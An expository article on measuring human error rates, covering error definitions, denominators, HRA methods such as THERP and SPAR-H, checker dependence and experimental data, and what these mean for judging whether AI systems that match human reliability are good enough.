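# Human reliability as a benchmark for AI systems: how often skilled people err, and whether matching them is enough

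## What counts as an error and how an error rate is stated

Human reliability is the probability that a person performs a task correctly when the task comes up. Engineers estimate it, as they do the reliability of pumps and valves, because a power station, an aircraft or an operating theatre can fail through human error as well as faulty parts. Psychologists, safety regulators and hospital researchers have gathered figures on it for decades by breaking jobs into steps, running experiments, watching people at work, asking a second expert to repeat a judgement, or counting accidents.

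People who argue over whether an AI system is ready to drive a car or read a scan usually compare it with a human, and many treat "as good as a human" as the standard. But the human error rate depends heavily on what counts as an error and what the number of errors is divided by. The same driving record can yield a rate of one failure in ten billion or one in two hundred. Even a sound figure doesn't settle whether matching people is enough in a job where errors kill.

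### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

No definition of error is generally accepted, as the psychologist James Reason acknowledges in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*. For comparing people with machines, the most useful starting point comes from the nuclear industry. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) defines an error as an action outside the limits that the system can tolerate, whether or not anyone is to blame. An operator who scratches his nose does something that no procedure mentions, but this is an error only if it could degrade the plant. The definition covers steps that people leave out or do wrongly, in the wrong order or at the wrong time. Extended to judgements such as a diagnosis, it makes an error any action, omission or judgement that departs from what the task required, whether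 or not harm follows.

Psychologists usually sort errors by what the person intended. In a slip, the person has a sound plan but carries it out wrongly. *Why Do Errors Happen?*, a National Academies chapter on patient safety, gives the example of a physician who picks the right drug but writes 10 mg instead of the intended 1 mg. *Reducing error and influencing behaviour* (1999), guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes a chemist who transposed two figures in a calculation. As a result, the reaction ran with 70% of the base it needed, and the explosion destroyed the plant.

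A lapse is a failure of memory. In another of HSE's cases, a tanker driver broke off to answer a telephone, came back and drove away with the hose still attached. In a mistake, the person does what they meant to do, but the plan is wrong. An operator knew that a tank took about half an hour to fill. Nobody had told him that it now had a wider inlet pipe, so he dismissed the high-level alarms as impossible and the tank overflowed. Violations are deliberate departures from a rule, such as taking the guard off a machine. HSE regards them as usually well-meaning, because people want to get the job done.

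The type of error matters because each type occurs under different conditions. Experienced people make slips and lapses in familiar tasks, and HSE warns that training cannot eliminate them. Mistakes are more common in new situations. An error rate from routine work is therefore a poor guide to how the same people would do in an emergency. A performance-shaping factor is any condition that raises or lowers the chance of error, such as time pressure, fatigue or layout. *System changes to improve patient safety* (Nolan, 2000) gives the example of cash machines that return the card after the money. More people forget their card at these machines because they already have what they came for.

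Error rates also depend on whether violations are counted. HSE treats violations as separate from errors. Swain and Guttmann exclude only malevolent acts, and count a deliberate shortcut as an error if the operator believed it was correct or an improvement. Two observers using these two definitions could correctly report different error rates for the same crew in the same week.

### Errors, harm and recovery

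HSE's 1999 guidance counts something as an error only if it led to an undesirable outcome, a condition the nuclear handbook lacks. The shorter definition on HSE's website omits this condition. Swain and Guttmann insist that an operator who spills coffee on the control-room floor has made the same error as one who spills it on the control panel, and that the outcomes differ only by luck. They call the harmless version a "no-cost error" and treat it as a warning. A count that leaves out such errors depends on luck and the room's layout as well as on the operator's performance.

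Knowing the outcome also distorts judgements of whether anyone erred. Woods and Cook, in *Perspectives on Human Error*, describe a 1991 study in which Caplan, Posner and Cheney asked anaesthesiologists to rate the care in cases that differed only in outcome. The raters judged the care substandard when the patient did badly and acceptable otherwise. Error rates based on reviews of bad outcomes probably inherit some of this bias.

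People often recover from an error, meaning they notice and correct it before it does harm. Woods and Cook recount a 1947 study by Fitts and Jones, which found that American military pilots misread instruments and worked the wrong controls relatively often. Most of these errors caused no accident. The pilots frequently caught them, and those they missed usually did no harm unless something else also went wrong.

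Any worker has at least two error rates. If a clerk makes 20 errors in 1,000 entries and corrects 15 of them on rereading, the rate of errors made is 2% and the rate of errors left uncorrected is 0.5%. Either can be the right one to quote, but comparing a machine's first draft with a person's corrected copy mixes the two.

### Denominators and nines

Swain and Guttmann's basic measure is the human error probability:

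human error probability = errors of a given kind ÷ opportunities for that error

An error rate can be stated per opportunity, meaning per occasion on which the error could have happened. Two writers who had called this a "human error rate" later dropped the term because some readers assumed that a rate must be per unit of time. If a nurse gives 2,000 doses in 160 working hours and gets 10 of them wrong, the error rate is one in 200 doses, or one every 16 hours. If each patient receives ten doses and the errors fall at random, about one patient in 20 gets at least one wrong dose. All three figures are correct, but each gives a different impression of the nurse when stated alone.

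Engineers often state high reliability in nines. A success rate of 99% is two nines, 99.9% is three nines, or one failure in a thousand, and each additional nine divides the failure rate by ten. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025, described turning a demonstration into a product as a "march of nines", in which each nine takes about as much work as the one before.

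*Improving the Reliability of Health Care* (Nolan, Resar and colleagues, 2004) uses powers of ten for the same scale. If 90% of surgical patients receive their antibiotic on time, the failure rate is 10⁻¹, or one nine of reliability. The paper places most American health care at about that level and the safety of airline passengers at 10⁻⁶. It does not say whether the aviation figure is per flight, per passenger or per hour, so the size of the gap is unclear.

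### How small probabilities compound

A job with many steps gives many opportunities. If the probability of error at each step is p, the probability of getting through n steps without any error is (1 − p)ⁿ, and so

probability of at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the error rate per step, p, is 2%, the chance of at least one error is 40% over 25 steps and 87% over 100. If p is 1%, the chances are 22% and 63%. *Calculating medication error rates*, from Medical Algorithms, reproduces a table by Nolan with the same figures for the 1% rate. The formula also shows that for a worker to have a 99% chance of finishing 100 steps without error, p can be at most about 0.01%, or one error in 10,000 steps.

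People arguing about AI constantly use this arithmetic, often without stating its assumptions. One is that the steps are independent, meaning that a failure at one step doesn't change the chance of failure at the next. Real errors cluster, a pattern called dependence. A tired worker gets several things wrong in one afternoon, or one misreading makes everything after it wrong. In the extreme case, where all 100 steps fail together or not at all, the chance of any error stays at 2%, although the average number of errors per job is still two. Dependence does the most harm when a second person is supposed to catch the first person's errors but trusts that person's work instead.

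The formula also leaves out recovery. If the worker catches and corrects nine errors in ten, the probability of an uncorrected error falls from 2% to 0.2% per step, and the chance that at least one survives 100 steps falls from 87% to 18%. The formula also assumes that all jobs are equally difficult. Suppose half of all jobs carry a 1% risk per step and the other half 5%. Using the average risk of 3%, the formula predicts at least one error in 95% of 100-step jobs. The true figure is 81%, because the easier jobs finish without an error more often than the average risk implies.

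These complications are hard to tell apart in data. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the compounding model to AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Ord assumed a constant risk of failure for every minute that a human would need for the task. Under this assumption, doubling the length of the task squares the chance of success, and each further nine of reliability, such as going from 90% to 99%, cuts the manageable length to about a tenth. The people who attempted the same tasks did not fit the model. About half succeeded at tasks of an hour and a half, which would imply about 6% at twelve hours, but more than 20% succeeded at that length. People may go back and repair earlier failures, but Ord noted that pooling stronger and weaker people would produce the same pattern.

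Zhao (2026) reports in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that Ord has since dropped the constant-risk account for AI agents too, and now thinks their risk of failure declines as a task goes on. Zhao proves that curves of success against task length cannot establish this decline, because a mixture of easier and harder tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same curve.

### One fatal decision in ten billion

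An error rate can depend heavily on its denominator, as an estimate in Alyssa Vance's *Humans are very reliable agents* (2022) shows. Vance, writing on the internet forum LessWrong, wanted to explain why self-driving cars lagged behind other uses of AI. The United States has around one road death per 100 million miles of driving. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, one decision in ten billion is fatal. (That is ten nines of reliability, but the post prints eleven. Quoting odds helps avoid such slips.) Vance compared this with models of the day that failed between once in 1,000 and once in 33,000 attempts. The model figures are now out of date, but the human estimate still deserves attention because it depends on the figure of 100 decisions per mile, which Vance offered only as a rough guess.

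The table keeps the death rate per mile fixed and changes only the opportunity. The speed and the yearly mileage are round numbers for illustration.

| Opportunity | Assumption | Odds of a death |
|---|---|---|
| One decision | 100 decisions per mile | 1 in 10 billion |
| One mile | none | 1 in 100 million |
| One hour at the wheel | 30 miles per hour | about 1 in 3.3 million |
| One year of driving | 10,000 miles | 1 in 10,000 |
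| Fifty years of driving | 10,000 miles a year | about 1 in 200 |

Vance called human drivers "ridiculously reliable", and the top row bears that out. Few people would say it of the bottom row.

A commenter on the post, ArthurB, replied that drivers make far more than 100 decisions per mile and can correct most of the wrong ones with another decision. This seems the most damaging objection, since it means that Vance's error rate is deaths divided by decisions, which leaves out errors that killed no one. Suppose a driver misjudges something once in 10,000 decisions, which is once every 100 miles at Vance's 100 decisions per mile. For only one decision in ten billion to be fatal, all but one in a million of those misjudgements must cause no death. The estimate would then reflect recovery, luck and forgiving roads far more than accurate decisions. Ivan Vendrov made a related point about machines,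 that labelling images correctly is a different achievement from avoiding catastrophe, and that a driver who cannot make out what lies ahead can slow down.

Other commenters gave part of the credit to engineers. RedMan observed that a century of road and vehicle design has made crashes easier to avoid and less deadly. Another reader said much the same of surgery, which killed far more patients before its tools and procedures improved. JBlack answered that this hardly matters to someone choosing between a human and a machine today, who can judge people by how reliable they are with existing tools and training. That is a sound way to choose, but it does not show that the reliability comes from the person or would survive a change in tools. Bucky added that if people were unreliable at a task, it would not exist or would be less demanding. Examples such as driving and flying have therefore already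 been selected or adapted to suit human ability.

ArthurB and Douglas_Knight also disagreed about whether the average driver is the right benchmark. ArthurB objected that the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or texting, and that an attentive, rested driver does much better. Douglas_Knight accepted this but argued that if robots replaced every driver, they would have to beat the mean. If they replaced only taxi drivers, the comparison would be with taxi drivers, who are probably sober.

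### Four meanings of "human-level"

That exchange turns on an ambiguity in the phrase "human-level", which people use for at least four different standards.

It can mean the average practitioner. That average has to be weighted by how much work each person does, since a few bad drivers who cover many miles affect it more than their number suggests. It can also mean a careful practitioner with ordinary skill who is rested, sober and paying attention. This is the standard ArthurB had in mind, and it is harder to measure because accident records seldom show the attentiveness of drivers who did not crash.

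Others use the best practitioner as the human benchmark, but with few cases per person, someone can look best by chance. If 100 pharmacists all have the same 1% chance of error on each prescription and each fills 300, about five will make no errors by chance alone. Anyone looking for the best pharmacist will pick one of those five, who is no more reliable than the other 99.

The last meaning is the person together with the checks around them. Woods and Cook quote a study of British air traffic control by Hughes, Randall and Shapiro, who attributed the system's reliability to the way controllers, chiefs and assistants worked together. They found no single part that explained it. The equipment failed regularly for months during their fieldwork, the rules could not cover every circumstance, and the controllers were as prone to error as anyone else.

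The four standards can differ widely, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the average pharmacist makes 10 errors per 1,000 prescriptions, a careful one makes 5, and the best one makes 2. If a colleague checks the average pharmacist's work and catches 90% of the errors, 1 per 1,000 remains. An AI system that makes 4 errors per 1,000 is better than the average pharmacist and the careful one, but worse than the best one and the average one whose work is checked. If the same colleague checked the system's output and caught the same share of its errors, 0.4 per 1,000 would remain. But the colleague might not catch the same share, because a machine may err in ways that a pharmacist does not expect, or may be right so often that the colleague stops looking for errors.

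## Error probabilities estimated by breaking a task into steps

The pharmacists' error rates in that example were hypothetical, but a researcher could find real ones by counting errors, because pharmacists fill prescriptions all day. Error rates for nuclear plant crews in a serious accident can't be found this way, because most crews never face one and there are almost no cases to count. In human reliability analysis, the analyst instead breaks the crew's task into steps that resemble work people have done many times, such as reading a meter or closing a valve, and then combines the error probabilities of the steps.

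Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), trace the method to the 1950s, when analysts at Sandia National Laboratories studied human error in aircraft weapons systems. Swain, a Sandia analyst, described an early procedure in *A Method for Performing a Human-Factors Reliability Analysis* (1963), and the technique moved to nuclear power in the 1970s. Engineers there use it in probabilistic risk assessment, which uses the failure probabilities of a plant's parts to estimate how often the plant will have an accident. Leaving people out of the assessment would mean assuming that they never fail. At Three Mile Island in 1979, for example, a backup cooling system was unavailable at first because staff had failed to restore it to service.

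### From a task to an event tree

The most widely used technique is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Swain and Guttmann set out in their nuclear handbook. *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Training Course* (Boring and Gertman, 2016) describes it in five steps. The analyst defines the human failures that could affect the plant, breaks each one into subtasks, estimates an error probability for each subtask, works out the effect on the system, and recommends changes if the result is too high. Breaking a task down is slow because it requires a mixed team of specialists to visit the site, talk and walk through the job with the people who do it, and watch crews in a simulator.

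The subtasks go into an event tree, a diagram that splits in two at each step, with success to the left and failure to the right. In Boring and Gertman's sample tree, operators must restore signal power, restore control power, close a valve and start a pump. If they fail to restore either power supply, the job fails. The other two steps have recovery paths, which give a second chance after an error. If the operators fail to close the valve, they can still close a second one, and if they fail to start the pump, the supervisor may start it.

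The sample tree has no numbers. THERP gives 0.3% to 1% as the error probability for a routine, repetitive operation, so this example assumes that each of the tree's six actions has a 1% chance of error and that none affects another. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path that ends in failure and adds the results. The two power supplies, which have no recovery path, contribute almost 2%. The valves and the pump contribute only about 0.01% each, because two attempts must go wrong for each to fail. The total is 2.0%. Without the second valve and the supervisor, it would be 3.9%.

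Analysts seldom use a table value, called the nominal probability, unchanged. In THERP, they multiply it by 1, 2, 4, 5 or 10 to allow for three performance-shaping factors: stress, the type of task, and the worker's experience. The result is the basic probability. If stress multiplied all six probabilities in the example by five, the chance that the job fails would rise from 2% to about 10%. Analysts then adjust the basic probability for dependence on earlier steps to get the conditional probability.

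Each nominal value also has an error factor that expresses its uncertainty. A probability of 0.3% with an error factor of 3 has a range of 0.1% to 0.9%. The nominal value is the median of a skewed distribution, so the mean is higher. With an error factor of 10, the mean is more than two and a half times the median.

The estimate depends heavily on matching each subtask to the right entry in the tables. Boring and Gertman show how this can go wrong with a concert pianist playing the first movement of Mozart's K. 453, which they put at 3,996 critical keystrokes. At THERP's rate for routine operations, the pianist would play between 12 and 40 wrong notes at every performance. They leave their students to work out why this is unlikely. The most plausible explanation is that a keystroke is not an operation in THERP's sense. A trained pianist plays whole phrases rehearsed for months, whereas the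 table describes separate actions by a plant worker. The problem is again the choice of denominator, because an analyst who splits a task too finely can greatly overestimate how often a skilled person errs.

### How much a second checker adds

The obvious way to reduce errors is to have someone check the work. If a worker errs once in 100 times and a checker misses an error once in 100 times, multiplying the two gives one uncaught error in 10,000. That is right only if the two fail independently, and THERP's dependence equations allow for cases where they don't. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that all five are versions of a single formula:

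probability that the second person errs, given that the first has = a + (1 − a) × k

Here k is the second person's error probability when working independently, and a is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1. THERP sets a at 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. The table applies the equations to a worker and a checker who each have an error probability of 1%.

| Dependence | THERP equation | Checker errs after the worker has erred | Both err |
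|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Low | (1 + 19k) ÷ 20 | 6% | about 1 in 1,700 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) ÷ 7 | 15% | about 1 in 660 |
| High | (1 + k) ÷ 2 | 50% | about 1 in 200 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1 in 100 |

Even low dependence makes an uncaught error six times as likely as simple multiplication implies. At high dependence, the checker only about halves the error rate. In these equations, a better checker helps little at low dependence. Cutting the checker's own error probability from 1% to 0.1% lowers the chance of missing the worker's error only from 6% to 5.1%. Making the two people more independent helps far more, since going from high to low dependence cuts that chance from 50% to 6%.

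In the event tree above, the second valve and the supervisor act as checks of this kind. If both have high dependence on the attempts before them, the job's chance of failure rises from 2.0% to 3.0%, which removes about half the benefit of the second chances.

Analysts choose the level of dependence by asking whether the same people are involved, whether the actions come close together in time and place, and whether anything new would alert the second person. One exercise in Boring and Gertman's course assumes moderate dependence between a supervisor who reads out a procedure and an operator who carries it out. A failure can also make the next error less likely, for instance by setting off an alarm that makes everyone more alert.

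Each added checker helps less than the one before. Under SPAR-H, a simplified method that the NRC published in 2005, analysts must assume that the third error in a sequence has at least moderate dependence on the earlier ones, and the fourth at least high dependence. Suppose one worker and three checkers each have an error probability of 1%, and the first checker has low dependence. The chance that all four fail is then about 1 in 22,000, compared with 1 in 100 million if their errors were independent.

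### Three bad conditions in SPAR-H

SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human) estimates error probabilities without an event tree. It divides a task into diagnosis (working out what is wrong and what to do) and action (doing it). Diagnosis starts with a nominal error probability of 1% and action with 0.1%. The analyst then rates eight performance-shaping factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, equipment layout, fitness for duty, and work processes. Each rating has a multiplier that is applied to the nominal probability. For diagnosis, high stress multiplies it by 2, extreme stress by 5, and missing procedures by 50. Good conditions lower the probability, and plenty of extra time cuts it to a tenth.

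Consider a crew with barely enough time (a multiplier of 10), under extreme stress (5), facing a highly complex fault (5). Together these multiply the error probability by 250. For diagnosis this gives 1% × 250 = 250%, which is impossible. When three or more conditions are bad, SPAR-H therefore uses a correction:

corrected probability = (nominal × multiplier) ÷ (nominal × (multiplier − 1) + 1)

For the crew's diagnosis, this gives 2.5 ÷ 3.49, or 72%. The formula is equivalent to multiplying the odds of error, rather than the probability, by 250. A 1% chance is odds of 1 to 99, which become 250 to 99, or 72%. For the action, the same three conditions give 20%.

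Because the correction applies only when there are at least three bad conditions, adding a bad condition can lower the estimate. With barely enough time (10) and an inexperienced crew (10), the worksheet multiplies 1% by 100, which makes a failed diagnosis certain. Adding high stress (2) brings in the correction, and the estimate falls to 67%. The worksheet also adds the probabilities for diagnosis and action. This makes little difference when both are small, but for the crew in the example it gives 92%, whereas a 72% risk followed by a 20% risk for those who get through comes to 77%. SPAR-H is evidently meant for fairly reliable crews, and its estimates for desperate situations are rough.

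HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, which Kelly and Boring date to 1986, is even quicker. The analyst matches the whole task to one of a short list of generic types, each with a nominal error probability, and then identifies the conditions that make error more likely. Each condition has a maximum multiplier, and the analyst judges how much of that multiplier applies. For example, a shortage of time can multiply the probability by up to 11. If the analyst judges the shortage to be 40% as bad as it could be, the multiplier is 1 + 0.4 × (11 − 1), or 5, and a nominal 2% becomes 10%. Another analyst who judged it to be 80% as bad as it could be would get 18%.

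### Where the numbers come from

THERP's probabilities come from reactor control rooms, weapons factories and chemical plants, with experts' estimates used where data were missing. *Procedures for Using Expert Judgment to Estimate Human Error Probabilities* (Seaver and Stillwell, 1983), written for the NRC, explains how to make such estimates. In the 1980 draft of the THERP handbook, Swain and Guttmann considered the figures adequate for judging the relative merits of different equipment and procedures within a plant, and for "gross comparisons among plants". Treating a single THERP value as the rate at which humans err goes beyond the uses they described.

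Later methods borrow from THERP, so they offer little independent confirmation of its figures and probably share any errors in them. SPAR-H derives its probabilities from THERP's and uses the same dependence equations. The methods most common among US utilities, which come from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), also rely on THERP for the chance that operators carry out a response wrongly.

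The dependence equations have the weakest support. Yang and Park report that the values of 1/20, 1/7 and 1/2 had no documented technical basis. The handbook recommended revising them as data came in, yet analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years. Yang and Park have begun to replace them, using records of student operators starting up a simulated reactor. Professional operators made too few errors on the simplified simulator to provide useful data. For eight pairs of actions, Yang and Park estimated how much a failure on one raised the chance of failure on the other. The degrees of dependence ranged from 20% to 100%, all above THERP's moderate level of 14%.

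These estimates are very uncertain because each pair had only 12 to 16 trials, and only one or two students failed both actions. If one student had got one more step right, an estimate could have dropped from 100% to zero. There were also too few trials to detect low dependence. If five students fail the first action, the smallest possible estimate above zero is about 20%, when one of them also fails the second. Yang and Park call the analysis preliminary, but it does suggest that dependence varies too much between pairs of actions for one standard level to fit them all.

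### Analysts compared with simulator crews

A 2006 NRC review compared the methods with the agency's guidance on good practice and described their strengths, limits and data sources. The review checked how the methods are built, but testing their accuracy requires comparing their predictions with what crews do.

The International HRA Empirical Study compared analysts' estimates of error probabilities with the performance of 14 licensed crews in a simulator at the Halden reactor project in Norway. Kelly and Boring's timeline lists a benchmarking exercise there between 2006 and 2010. Teams of analysts using different methods received the same accident scenarios, including a ruptured steam generator tube and a loss of the water supply that cools the reactor, and estimated the probability that a crew would fail at each important action. Their estimates for the same action commonly differed by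 a factor of ten or more.

Some of that spread could have come from differences between the methods. A follow-up study therefore gave the same method to more than one team and used crews at an American plant's training simulator. Teams using the same method still disagreed, in some cases by a factor of ten or more. Error probabilities from these methods depend partly on the analyst's judgment, and the teams disagreed about what the crew would find difficult, so they chose different ratings and table entries.

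Fourteen crews are too few to show which team was right about the rarer errors. If all 14 succeed at an action, the true chance of failure could be as high as 19%, since that rate would produce 14 successes in a row about one time in twenty. Such a study can show that a method has rated a hard action as easy, but it cannot distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 10,000, and much of a plant's risk calculation depends on figures in that range.

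### Why analysts set minimum values

Multiplying small probabilities quickly produces implausibly low figures. If an accident requires a crew to fail at three separate actions, each with a failure probability of 1 in 1,000, and the analyst treats the failures as independent, the combined probability is one in a billion. Analysts doubt that any crew is that reliable, and they know that their models leave things out. EPRI's *Establishing Minimum Acceptable Values for Probabilities of Human Failure Events* (2010) describes a minimum value for these probabilities as a placeholder for causes of failure that no one has thought of. The NRC suggests that the combined probability of all the human failures in one accident sequence should not go below about 1 in 100,000, because analysts can hardly rule out random events such as a heart attack in the control room.

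EPRI proposed minimum error probabilities for single, simple actions. If time is short or the crew may be distracted, the minimum is 1 in 10,000. For a familiar, well-practised response with ample time and clear procedures, it is 1 in 100,000. If the crew also has a very long time to act and many indications that the response is needed, it is 1 in a million, and EPRI regards failure in that case as almost inconceivable. These limits are all far higher than Vance's figure of one fatal decision in ten billion, though that figure leaves out errors that killed no one. Even so, human reliability analysts are reluctant to assume an error probability below 1 in a million for a single task.

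There is no agreement on where to set the limits. EPRI surveyed US utilities and received seven replies from six of them. Four replies gave no minimum for single actions, and the other three gave 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. For combinations of failures, the limits ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 2 million, and three utilities had none. EPRI acknowledges that none of the published limits is based on objective evidence. The limit for single actions seldom matters, because the usual methods rarely produce such low figures. One utility had applied its limit to 3 of 253 human failures across four plants.

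A minimum that is set too high can also do harm. In some accidents at boiling-water reactors, the crew has tens of hours to start cooling a large pool of water, a simple action that they have trained for. A typical calculation gives a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure. The equipment is so reliable that even this small probability can make up a significant part of the estimated risk of core damage and draw attention away from faults that engineers could fix. A minimum value helps engineers even less than a calculated one, because it represents an unknown cause that they can't redesign the plant to remove. EPRI also reports that the 1 in 100,000 minimum has pushed some events at shut-down reactors out of the NRC's lowest risk category.

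### People as components

All these methods assign failure rates to people much as engineers do to parts such as valves, and critics object that people don't have fixed failure rates. Kelly and Boring contrast people with machines, which don't have bad days. A component typically fails often when new, then rarely, then often again as it wears out, whereas a person's reliability changes within a single day, with tiredness and the body's daily rhythm. People also notice their own mistakes. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker, whose argument Kelly and Boring summarise, goes further and argues that the phrase "human error" is itself misleading. In his view, an error is a symptom of trouble in people's tools, tasks and surroundings, and an investigation should start from it instead of ending there. At Three Mile Island, for example, a light on the control panel did not show the true position of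 a relief valve that had stuck open, and the operators, who had little training in how the plant worked as a whole, misread what was happening.

Analysts reply that their probabilities apply to a task under stated conditions, and that performance-shaping factors describe those conditions. One such factor is a misleading display, for which SPAR-H multiplies the probability of a wrong diagnosis by 50. An analyst who finds such a display has found something to fix, which is the purpose of THERP's last step. Newer methods such as ATHEANA and MERMOS partly address the criticism by having analysts first look for circumstances in which the procedures would serve a competent crew badly.

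This is a good answer to the charge that the rates are fixed, but it is less convincing on how people adapt. EPRI itself complains that analysts usually look at the crew in a "somewhat mechanistic way" and neglect the rest of the plant's organisation. It also notes that a crew that has misread the situation will go on failing only if it sticks to its mistake despite continuing evidence against it from the plant. The dependence equations don't distinguish this kind of failure from clumsiness in carrying out a correct plan.

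At Fukushima in 2011, the crews lost all the instruments and controls in the control room. Boring and Gertman note that methods of human reliability analysis have historically left out severe plant damage, the loss of live information and crews' ability to improvise. For such an accident, the first two omissions would make the error probabilities in the tables too low and the third would make them too high, and the tables don't show which effect would be larger.

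## Laboratory and simulator experiments on human error

In an experiment, the researcher sets the task and knows the right answer, so can count every error, including the harmless ones that accident records miss. Experiments can therefore test some of the error probabilities that human reliability analysts take from tables or expert judgement.

Much of the evidence on office work comes from Raymond Panko of the University of Hawai‘i, who has compiled studies of human error from many fields. In *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016), Panko concludes that people get 1% to 5% of simple but nontrivial mental actions wrong, whether they are writing, calculating or programming. *Thinking is Bad* (Panko, 2008) gives lower error rates, 0.2% to 0.5%, for mechanical actions such as typing a word, which is close to THERP's range for routine operations.

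### Errors in spreadsheets and code

In 14 experiments, 967 people worked alone to build spreadsheets from word problems. On average, 3.9% of their cells were wrong. Panko compares this with four large datasets from code inspection, in which a team of programmers reads through code looking for errors. The teams found errors in 1.9% to 3.7% of lines. These rates are probably too low, because inspectors can count only the errors they find, and Panko estimates that a team usually finds 60% to 80% of them. If the teams found 70%, the true range would be 2.7% to 5.3%.

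The spreadsheet average combines error rates that were counted in very different ways. *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) lists experiments with rates from 1% to 21%. The 21% rate is for formula cells only, before participants had a chance to correct their errors. A deliberately simple problem about building two walls gave a rate of about 2%. About half of the errors on that problem were omissions, partly because of the wording. Participants mostly forgot the number of workers, hours or days, which the instructions had packed into two short sentences.

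Across the experiments in that list, 51% of the spreadsheets contained at least one error, although most had only 25 to 50 cells. At an error rate of 3.9% per cell, the compounding formula predicts a higher share, 63% for 25 cells and 86% for 50. Differences between the tasks may explain part of the gap, and so may clustering, if some participants made far more errors than others.

Audits of spreadsheets in everyday use give broadly similar results. Panko combines audits of 85 spreadsheets and reports errors in 94%. Commercial firms did most of these audits and spent days on each spreadsheet. The spreadsheets may have been worse than average, if companies pay for audits of the ones that worry them. The percentage also depends on what the auditors count. A 1992 audit of 273 spreadsheets reported errors in only 11%, but it counted only errors large enough to increase a tax bill.

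Only three of the 85 spreadsheets have a reported error rate per cell (1.2%, 2.2% and 2.5%). Powell, Baker and Lawson used a quicker method, averaging 3.25 hours per spreadsheet, and found errors in 0.9% of cells. That figure, like those in the other studies, excludes numbers typed where a formula belonged. Panko attributes the lower rate to the shorter search, which is plausible, but the same argument could explain away any low result. A better test would have two inspectors search the same spreadsheet separately. If each found 20 errors and 10 of them were the same, the spreadsheet would contain about 40, assuming all were equally easy to find. None of the audits did this. The audits and experiments indicate that roughly 1% to 4% of cells are wrong, but not where in that range the rate lies.

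Finished software has far fewer errors than these rates suggest. Programmers remove about 90% of their errors before delivery, and Panko cites an error rate of 0.1% to 0.3% of lines after several stages of testing.

### Finding errors that already exist

Programmers need so much testing partly because people are poor at spotting errors. According to Panko, people who are proofreading find 81% of simple misspellings and 66% of harder ones. In nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, people inspecting spreadsheets found 60% of the errors on average. Panko gives a range of 20% to 40% for a programmer inspecting code alone, although the 2008 paper gave 40% to 60%.

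Some errors are much harder to find than these averages imply. In an experiment by Anderson, experienced spreadsheet developers searched for 14 errors. Fewer than 60% of the developers caught even the simplest errors, more than 90% missed each of the three hardest, and nobody found all 14. Panko puts the detection rate for flaws in the design of a whole model, such as leaving out a cost, at roughly zero.

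Extra inspectors catch fewer errors than they would if each person's misses were independent. In Panko's 1999 experiment, individuals found 63% of the errors in a spreadsheet and teams of three found 83%. If three people each missed 37% of errors independently, all three would miss only 5%, but the teams missed 17%. This is probably because some errors are hard for everyone to find. THERP's equations treat dependence as an effect of one person's failure on another's, but shared difficulty also makes failures dependent, even when the inspectors never speak to each other.

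This matters wherever a person checks a machine's work, because someone who writes 97% of formulas correctly may still miss 40% of the errors in formulas written by a machine.

### Experience and confidence

Experience reduces errors less than most people expect. Panko reports that beginners typically make about twice as many errors as experienced people at the same task, and that the improvement soon levels off. Part of the evidence is a THERP table, which defines a novice as anyone with less than six months in the job and is not purely experimental. But studies of other tasks, including typing and reading X-rays, found a similar ratio.

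Panko and Sprague gave the wall problem to undergraduates, MBA students with little experience of building spreadsheets, and MBA students with at least 250 hours of it. The experienced group's error rate was 1.1% of cells, compared with 2.1% for the other MBA students and 2.2% for the undergraduates. The differences were not significant, but the experienced group had only 17 people, so the study may have missed a real halving of the error rate.

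Task difficulty can matter more than experience. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, a collection of error data for the NRC by Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, includes a driving study by Patten and colleagues. Experienced drivers had an error rate of 12% on simple tasks and 25% on complex ones, while inexperienced drivers had rates of 21% and 32%. The experienced drivers therefore did worse on complex tasks than the inexperienced drivers did on simple ones. All these comparisons use tasks that both groups can attempt, so they don't show that a beginner could do an expert's job with only twice as many errors.

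People also underestimate how often they err. Panko and Featherman asked students to estimate the chance that they had made an error in a spreadsheet they built. The median estimate was 10%, but 86% had made one. When the class heard the result, well over half raised their hands to say they were among the 14% who had not. Panko notes that researchers have also found overconfidence among experts in many fields.

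Panko also recounts a study in which drivers pressed the wrong pedal about once an hour, though its director had feared the error would be too rare to measure. Very few hours of driving end in a death, so drivers must correct nearly all of these errors in time or make them where they do no harm.

### Rare targets and the prevalence effect

People are more likely to miss a search target when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. When Wolfe and colleagues cut the proportion of trials with a target from 50% to 1% in an artificial baggage-screening task, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained searchers can miss 40% or more of targets when targets appear in 10% of trials or fewer.

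The effect also appears when only one kind of target is rare. In an experiment in *How did I miss that*, people searched for both specific objects and anything belonging to certain categories. The task imitates that of a radiologist who is looking for one disease but should notice others. When the two kinds of target were equally common, participants missed 23% of the category targets and 9% of the specific objects. When the specific objects were four times as common as the category targets, those rates changed to 37.5% and 5%.

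Training doesn't remove the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites experiments showing it in radiologists and airport security officers, and others in which drivers were less likely to notice hazards that had become rare. The quoted miss rates are as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. Low prevalence alone probably doesn't account for such high rates, since the targets themselves may be hard to see.

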